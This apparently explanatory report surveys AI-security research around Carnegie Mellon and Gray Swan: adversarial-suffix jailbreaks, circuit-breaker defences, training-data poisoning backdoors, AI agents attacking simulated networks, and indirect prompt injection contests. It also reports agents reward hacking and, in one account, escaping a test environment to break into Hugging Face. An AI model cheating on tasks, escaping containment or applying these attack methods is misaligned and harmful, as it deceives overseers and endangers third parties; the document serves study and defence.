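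However, working code lets people use an attack they could not have built themselves, and nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. According to Metz, the researchers held back some of their suffixes, but this cannot have protected much when the code could produce more. Their case for releasing the code seems stronger on timing, because in 2023 a chatbot that misbehaved mostly repeated things already on the internet. The code also gave other researchers a common attack to test their defences against.

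Carnegie Mellon's announcement credited the School of Computer Science, CyLab and the Center for AI Safety. The Defense Department's research agency DARPA, the Air Force, the Army and the National Science Foundation funded the work, and the Center for AI Safety provided computing power.

### Filters, smoothing and HarmBench

The suffixes were mostly gibberish, so one early defence was to filter out prompts with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model gives a low probability. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) noted in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that these filters work only against attackers who do not adapt to them.

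SmoothLLM applied randomized smoothing to prompts by changing some characters at random in each of several copies of a prompt, instead of adding noise to pixels. Adversarial suffixes are fragile, so these changes often stop them from working, while a person's request usually remains understandable. Another defence, erase-and-check, deletes parts of the prompt and runs a safety filter on what is left. Both defences run a model many times for each prompt, which is expensive for a company with millions of users.

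A company can also have a second model check the conversation. Meta released Llama Guard for this purpose in December 2023. Kolter's group ran GCG on it the day it came out and found a string that made it rate harmful requests as safe. Meta had not claimed that Llama Guard could resist such attacks, but the result shows that a filter that is itself a language model can have the same weakness as the model it protects.

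By early 2024, many groups were publishing attacks and defences, but each used its own tests, so their results were hard to compare. HarmBench, which appeared that February, offered a common set of harmful requests, a range of attacks, and a classifier to judge the answers. Zou and Wang worked on it with researchers from the Center for AI Safety and elsewhere, but neither Kolter nor Fredrikson was an author, so it is related to the Carnegie Mellon work without being a CyLab project.

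The HarmBench team also tried adversarial training, which had worked fairly well for malware detectors. They trained a version of Mistral-7B, an open model, to refuse requests with GCG suffixes. In Zou and colleagues' later tests, GCG succeeded against it 7.8% of the time, compared with 88.7% for the standard chat version of Mistral. But PAIR, an attack in which another language model writes and revises the prompts, still succeeded 59.9% of the time.

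Other researchers produced faster or stronger variants of GCG, but the gains seem to have been modest. A 2025 post in the blog track of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, called the variants "marginally improved successors".

### Circuit breakers

Zou, Fredrikson and Kolter's own defence grew out of representation engineering, a project they published with others in October 2023. As a language model processes text, each layer produces an internal state, a long list of numbers that the next layer works from. The researchers looked for directions in these states that correspond to concepts such as truthfulness. They could then measure how strongly a concept was present, or strengthen or weaken it by adding or subtracting its direction. Gray Swan, the researchers' own company, calls this "a monumental advancement" in *Frontier Research That Has Defined the AI Security Field*. The technique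 also helps attackers. By weakening the direction for refusal, Zou and colleagues made the ordinary Llama-3-8B model comply with 91% of harmful requests.

In June 2024, the researchers used a model's internal states for a defence they called circuit breakers. Nobody can train a model against every prompt that might lead to a harmful answer, but whichever prompt an attacker uses, the model has to pass through the internal states that produce the answer. The researchers trained the model so that those states no longer led to harmful answers.

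They needed two sets of text. One contained harmful answers, mostly without the requests, because a model that saw the request might refuse and never enter the harmful state. The other contained ordinary conversations and, for Llama-3, extra examples of proper refusals. They also kept an unchanged copy of the model for comparison. Training then minimised

L = c₁ · max(0, cos(h, h₀)) + c₂ · ‖g − g₀‖

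In the first term, h₀ is the original model's internal state on a harmful text and h is the new model's state on the same text. Their cosine, cos(h, h₀), is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, if states had only two numbers and the original was (3, 4), a new state of (3, 4) would give a cosine of 1, and (4, −3) would give 0, because 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. Real states have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same. Taking the maximum of the cosine and 0 stops the training from pushing a state past a right angle.

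The second term preserves the model's normal behaviour. It is the distance between g₀ and g, the old and new states on an ordinary text, and it grows whenever training disturbs that behaviour. The constants c₁ and c₂ set the balance between the two terms. Training begins with all the weight on the first term and gradually shifts until both are weighted equally.

If an attack gets the new model to start a harmful answer, the model's internal state shifts away from the one needed to continue, and the text tends to become incoherent. In one test, the researchers wrote the beginning of a harmful answer for the model, and its internal states had diverged from the original model's before it generated a word.

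They tested the defence on HarmBench against nine kinds of attack that they had not used in training. The table gives the attack success rate for some of them. In prefilling, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer. In an embedding attack, the attacker directly sets the numbers that represent the input tokens, and can choose values that no typed text could produce.

| Attack | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B, adversarially trained | Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers |
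|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Embedding | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |

Adversarial training did slightly better than circuit breakers against GCG, the attack it was designed for, and much worse against the other attacks in the table. It also seems to have reduced the model's conversational performance more. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, the adversarially trained model got 6.00, against 7.60 for the standard Mistral, though other differences in training may explain part of the gap. With circuit breakers, Mistral scored 7.53, and Llama-3 went from 8.05 to 8.00. Their scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by half a point or less.

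The drawback was more visible in refusals. On a sample of real conversations with chatbots, Llama-3 wrongly refused 2.2% of requests before the change and 6.2% after it. Mistral's rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4%. Zou and colleagues claimed "almost no penalty on standard capability", which is fair for the test scores but leaves out the increase in harmless requests refused.

The defence also depends on which harms the developers include in training. Models trained on one category of harm resisted requests in that category well but often did worse on others. The defence cannot protect an image classifier from attacks like the panda example, because no label is harmful in itself. When attackers altered the pixels of images given to a chatbot to get a harmful answer, circuit breakers cut the success rate by 84%.

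The researchers also compared circuit breakers with a simpler method, a small classifier that reads the model's internal states and stops the answer if they look harmful. When set to refuse equally often, the classifier cut the average attack success rate on Llama-3 from 32.6% to 6.8% over five settings, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers. This is a good result for a method that leaves the model unchanged, but the attackers in this test did not know about the classifier.

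A month later, in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) put the defence to a harder test, using an embedding attack adapted to break it. The attack always succeeded, so the original robustness claims may have been too high. Anyone who downloads an open model can make such an attack, but users of a commercial chatbot cannot, because it requires the model's parameters.

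### Poisoned training data

An attacker could also act much earlier, by planting text on the internet that developers might collect as training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether the effects of such text would survive the later training that turns a model into a polite chatbot. Yiming Zhang and Daphne Ippolito of Carnegie Mellon worked on the paper with researchers from ETH Zurich, Meta and Google DeepMind.

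The researchers replaced 0.1% of a training dataset of 100 billion tokens, about 100 million tokens, with poisoned documents. They used this data to train models of five sizes from scratch, with 600 million to 7 billion parameters, then gave the models ordinary training in helpfulness and safety. Three of their four attacks used a backdoor, which is bad behaviour meant to appear only when a prompt contains a secret trigger phrase.

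- The first backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish. It worked on up to 100% of prompts with the trigger, and without the trigger the model seemed normal, so routine testing would probably miss it.
- The second was meant to make the model repeat its prompt, which may include a company's confidential instructions. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, it leaked more than a good handwritten attack on a clean model did.
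- The third was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. Safety training overwrote it, and the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones by the researchers' measure.
- The fourth attack had no trigger. It gave the model a false belief, for example that California is larger than Texas, or a preference for one brand of printer. The bias survived and would affect anyone who asked.

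The gibberish attack still worked when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned, or one token in 100,000. An attacker could plausibly poison that much. Earlier research had estimated that someone could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia by timing edits to land just before one of the site's regular snapshots. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the full dataset from which the researchers drew their text, so those edits alone could poison about 0.27% of that dataset.

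The failure of the jailbreak backdoor is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about larger models. With the trigger, the poisoned models often wrote nonsense instead of a refusal, so the poisoning had some effect. Zhang and colleagues suggested that their models, which received only about 5% of a full training run, may not have been capable enough to learn the behaviour. Another group had found that backdoors could survive safety training, though it had inserted them after the main training.

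Developers could filter out gibberish, but false claims in ordinary English are much harder to spot. Zhang told CyLab that removing poisoned documents was "kind of like whack-a-mole", because attackers could probably find a way around any method.

### Automated suffixes and newer models

The 2023 success rates are out of date because companies have replaced all five commercial models in the first table. The rates had already begun to fall by December 2023, when Kolter's suffix worked on GPT-3.5 about half the time, GPT-4 was harder to break, and Anthropic had made Claude 1 much more robust. Developers of open models made less progress. Meta released Llama-3 nine months after the paper, and GCG still succeeded against it 44.5% of the time when the attacker had the model's parameters.

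Research since then has not given a clear answer for the best-defended systems. *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), the post from the conference blog, compared the field to a new ImageNet competition, in which researchers chase higher scores on familiar tests. Because breaking a model already known to be breakable adds little, the post urged researchers to attack systems whose developers claim they are robust, such as circuit breakers. A high success rate on an old open model therefore reveals little about a commercial chatbot in 2026, which may have filters and better training. A low rate for the original GCG would not prove much either, because developers have had three years to prepare for that attack.

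## Testing AI agents and automating cyberattack and defence, 2016 to 2026

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

Computers were attacking ordinary software without human help well before GCG automated attacks on chatbots. In August 2016, seven autonomous systems competed for most of a day in Las Vegas in the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge, run by the research agency DARPA. Mayhem won the $2 million first prize. It was built by ForAllSecure, a company that David Brumley had founded with two of his Carnegie Mellon students. Brumley was also director of CyLab at the time, but the entry was the company's.

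Every system received the same programs, in compiled form and without the source code. It had to keep its own copies running, find their flaws, swap in repaired versions, and prove to the referee that rivals' copies were still vulnerable. The score for each program in each round was

score = availability × security × evaluation

Availability had a maximum of 100 and fell if a repair slowed the program or broke one of its functions. Security was 2 if no rival broke into the program and 1 if any did. Evaluation rose from 1 to 2 with the share of rivals that the system broke into. A repair that cut availability from 100 to 80 was well worth making if it kept attackers out, because it doubled the security score. If no rival had found the flaw, the same repair lost a fifth of the points without any benefit.

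Mayhem looked for flaws using fuzzing and symbolic execution. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs and watches for crashes. It is fast but can miss a flaw that appears only when four bytes of the input have one exact value, since a random guess has a one in 4.3 billion chance of matching it. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown, as in algebra, collects the conditions that lead to each part of the program, and solves them to find an input that reaches it. This is much slower, so Mayhem used it to get past the points where fuzzing got stuck. To repair flaws, Mayhem added checks to the compiled program, weighing the likely protection against the lost speed. Installing a repair also took the program offline for a round.

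Mayhem won even though part of it failed during the final. It then competed against human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference that week and finished last of 15 teams.

### Student puzzles as a test for AI

Brumley and Carnegie Mellon's student hacking team had started picoCTF, the free contest for school students, in 2013. Each puzzle hides a short piece of text called a flag, for example in an encrypted message or behind a flaw in a small program, and players earn points by finding it and typing it in. This format also suits AI testing, because a computer can mark the answers with little room for dispute.

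In 2023, researchers at Princeton University built a test called InterCode-CTF from 100 picoCTF puzzles, which were made for teenagers, and GPT-4 solved 40 of them. About 18 months later, by the end of 2024, the nonprofit Palisade Research had solved 95 with newer models and fairly simple prompting. Many people post their picoCTF solutions online, so some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. The puzzles also rarely involve more than one machine, while a break-in at a company usually means moving through many.

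### Planning an attack across a network

In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) tested models on whole networks. The group included Bauer and Sekar of CyLab. Keane Lucas, who had led the malware studies with Bauer, was by then at Anthropic, which makes some of the models they tested.

The researchers built 40 simulated company networks of 22 to 50 machines. They designed ten by hand, some from public reports of real break-ins, and generated the other 30 by computer to resemble real layouts. One of the 40 copied the network of Equifax, the credit agency, where attackers in 2017 moved from public web servers to 48 databases of personal data. The goal in each network was to copy important files or take full control of important machines.

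They first tried existing attack systems on ten of the networks. In most of these systems, the model types commands as a person would and reads the output. Nearly all the attempts failed. The best system, which used a prompt written with an expert from a leading AI company, got some of the data in two networks. Depending on the model and the network, 47% to 90% of its commands were irrelevant to the goal, and it often made mistakes in the relevant ones. Output also accumulated in the model's working text. In one run, a single command returned more than 30,000 characters, mostly file paths.

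Incalmo gives the model less to do by having it choose among five broad actions, such as scanning a network or copying data out, which ordinary software written by the researchers carries out. Other software records what the attack has found, so the model can look up facts. Singer and colleagues compared Incalmo with the best earlier system on all 40 networks, using Anthropic's Sonnet 4 for both and giving each five tries per network.

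| Result | Best earlier system | Incalmo |
|---|---|---|
| Reached at least one target in at least one try | 3 networks | 37 networks |
| Reached at least one target in all five tries | 0 | 28 |
| Reached at least half of the targets over five tries | 0 | 21 |
| Reached every target over five tries | 0 | 9 |

The researchers emphasise the result in the first row, which is a generous measure, but equally generous to both systems. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees. In the three networks where Incalmo failed, the model did not seem to account for the fact that a scan from inside a network can show things that a scan from outside misses. In other networks, it sometimes stopped after reaching one target, without checking for others.

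The size of the model mattered less than the software around it. With Incalmo, each of ten models succeeded in six to nine of the ten networks used for this comparison, and small models with Incalmo did better than large ones without it. When the researchers replaced the five broad actions with 19 narrower ones, every model failed in every network. Sonnet 3.5 also failed in all three networks they tried when it had to work out the commands for all five actions itself. Those 37 successes therefore depended heavily on the skill of the people who wrote the actions. The experiment showed that the models of the time could plan an attack but could not reliably carry one out.

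Singer and colleagues used only known flaws, and nobody was defending the networks. They could not test OpenAI's reasoning models because the company's safeguards blocked the attacks. They told the leading model companies about their results and released the code, arguing that such tools have historically helped defenders more than attackers. That may be right for companies that would otherwise never pay for a professional test, but only if defenders use the tool and fix what it finds.

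In December 2025, Fredrikson, Kolter and Zou, with researchers from Stanford and elsewhere, published a test comparing AI agents with human professionals on a live network. Gray Swan's summary says that agents "can outperform 90% of human professionals". The best agent beat nine of the ten professionals in the test, which is impressive, but ten people are too few to support a percentage about the profession.

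### Newer models without the extra layer

A year later, a model could do much more of this by itself. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had spent five months building with the security firm SpecterOps. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had stronger security controls than its earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported these results:

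| OpenAI model | Runs that took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models came up with hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its networks before. No model had finished the institute's earlier, much weaker network until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

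The institute had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, so members of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra should not get the same results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might notice an intruder during 15 hours of attempts, though many companies have failed to notice intruders for months.

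The two studies used different networks, so their success rates are not directly comparable. But Singer and colleagues' finding that the software around a model matters more than the model is probably out of date. It was true of models that could not reliably run the right command. The latest models can write the tools that Incalmo's designers had to supply, although good software around them may still make an attack faster or cheaper.

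### The Cyber Autonomy Initiative

Bauer and Sekar now direct CyLab's Cyber Autonomy Initiative, which studies automated attack and defence together. Three of its four parts will cover the basic abilities of such systems, the computing infrastructure they need, and how people should work with them. The fourth is the Cyber Autonomy Arena, a planned shared environment where complete attack and defence systems would compete.

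The Arena would add defenders, the biggest thing missing from both Incalmo and Zero Energy. An attack that works on an unwatched network might fail once a defending system starts cutting off machines. A defence can also do harm by shutting down something the company needs, which is why the Grand Challenge scored availability. The Arena resembles that contest in some ways, but DARPA wrote the contest's programs for a single event, while CyLab wants outsiders to keep contributing attacks, defences, models and data. The Arena would also need a way to measure how hard each environment is, since beating a weak defence on an easy network means little.

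Amazon became a founding sponsor in September 2026, as it had been for CyLab's earlier initiatives on connected devices and company networks. According to CyLab, Amazon can give its views on the direction of the research and take part in technical advisory work. CyLab describes the Arena as vendor-neutral, but Amazon sells cloud security, and its products could one day be among the systems compared. Open code would let a rival rerun a test it thought unfair, but it would not address any influence the sponsors had over which tests to build.

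### Gray Swan and its Arena

Fredrikson, Kolter and Zou founded Gray Swan AI, a Pittsburgh company that builds on their research on attacking language models. Fredrikson is its chief executive. Its early products were: Cygnet, a line of language models hardened with circuit breakers; Cygnal, a filter that sits between users and a model; and Shade, which automatically attacks a customer's model to find weaknesses. The company also tests models before release for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). It is separate from CyLab, although Fredrikson is on CyLab's core list.

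Gray Swan's best-known project is also called the Arena but is unrelated to CyLab's. It is a website where people compete for prizes by getting AI models to break their rules. When it opened in September 2024, most of the targets were chatbots. Fredrikson told Kahn that contestants broke some Chinese open models within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took them many hours, but they usually succeeded within about a day. The most successful contestant was a lawyer from Melbourne.

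Later contests tested AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. If an agent reads web pages or emails, an attacker can hijack it by hiding instructions in that content, without talking to the agent directly. This is called indirect prompt injection. In a spring 2025 contest, participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents, and more than 60,000 succeeded.

In March 2026, Gray Swan published *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, a study of a later contest with a harder goal. Attackers had to make an agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. For example, an assistant asked to summarise someone's emails might forward a private document and then return a normal summary. Most people read only the final answer, so they would have no reason to check what else the agent had done. The contest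 covered agents that call other software, write code, or operate a computer. The study's 31 authors included Lama Ahmad of OpenAI, Xander Davies of the AI Security Institute, and all three of Gray Swan's founders.

Gray Swan relaunched the Arena in October 2026 with a contest on indirect prompt injection and $300,000 in prizes, its largest so far. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI funded the prizes. Setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than tricking a chatbot, and Fredrikson said that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. The public contests use models with their safeguards on. Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI companies, in which vetted participants sign confidentiality agreements and sometimes attack models without safeguards.

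A more general contest in November 2026 drew 4,508 people, of whom 1,179 broke at least one model. They made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% worked. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Even 0.3% is less reassuring than it looks. If each attempt has a chance p of working, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

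1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.003, the chance of at least one success reaches 50% after about 230 attempts and 95% after about 1,000, if the attempts are independent. Real attempts are not independent, because a skilled attacker learns from failures and an unskilled one may repeat the same bad idea. But an attacker who can post text on thousands of web pages does not need a high success rate, as Bauer's objection to averages would suggest.

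### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website with 17 tests and reports on 78 models. Some of the tests measure how well a model resists attempts to get help with chemical or biological weapons. Others measure how agents behave when nobody is attacking them.

The test that drew the most attention measured reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to appear to have completed its task. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and counted how often they cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and two of Anthropic's models in 4.1%. Google DeepMind's results ranged from 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the worst in the test. The seven models that cheated least were all from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато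 менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

Cheating of this kind can harm others. InternetUA also reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a security test. A low average over 25 ordinary tasks is weak evidence of how often an agent would do something similar.

### Whether Gray Swan is independent

Gray Swan earns money from companies whose models it ranks in public, and those companies also pay for the prizes in its contests. Kolter, a founder of Gray Swan, has a closer tie to one of them, OpenAI, whose model got the firm's best score for cheating. He joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and became chair of its Safety and Security Committee, which can delay the release of a model. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware kept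 him in that role. He was to sit on the board of the nonprofit that controls the company and attend meetings of the company's own board as an observer.

The score may still be right. Google DeepMind is a customer and sponsor too, and one of its models came last, so paying Gray Swan does not guarantee a good result. Kolter's post at OpenAI is an oversight role, and someone who does it well should want to hear bad news. His knowledge of how attacks work is also a good reason to give him the job.

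A company that hires Gray Swan before a release learns what kinds of attack Gray Swan's researchers use and can then train its model to resist them. The model would become more secure in general, but some of the improvement might apply only to Gray Swan's tests. Gray Swan sensibly keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data, but outsiders therefore cannot easily rerun the tests.

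The tracker has other possible conflicts of interest. It includes a result for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL under the label "Gray Swan Cygnet", which suggests that Gray Swan is grading its own product alongside other companies' products. On 2 December, Gray Swan also credited Meta on the reward hacking test, so one of the ranked companies may have helped make that test.

Many people who test AI models have similar problems. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported doubts about the whole field's independence and the quality of its science. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the standard that evaluators should not own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Few groups with the necessary skills and access are entirely free of such ties. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, received no money directly from AI companies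 in 2025, though its rules allow it to. But 38% of its revenue that year came from donations that OpenAI and Anthropic employees made from their personal holdings.

That figure is public because Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* commits it to reporting the share every year and to saying whenever a company has paid for an evaluation. Gray Swan also has an independence policy for the tracker. The most useful disclosures from a commercial firm would be how much of its revenue comes from each company it ranks, and which models it tested privately before scoring them in public. Readers could then check whether models from the firm's customers do better on its tests than on tests run by others.
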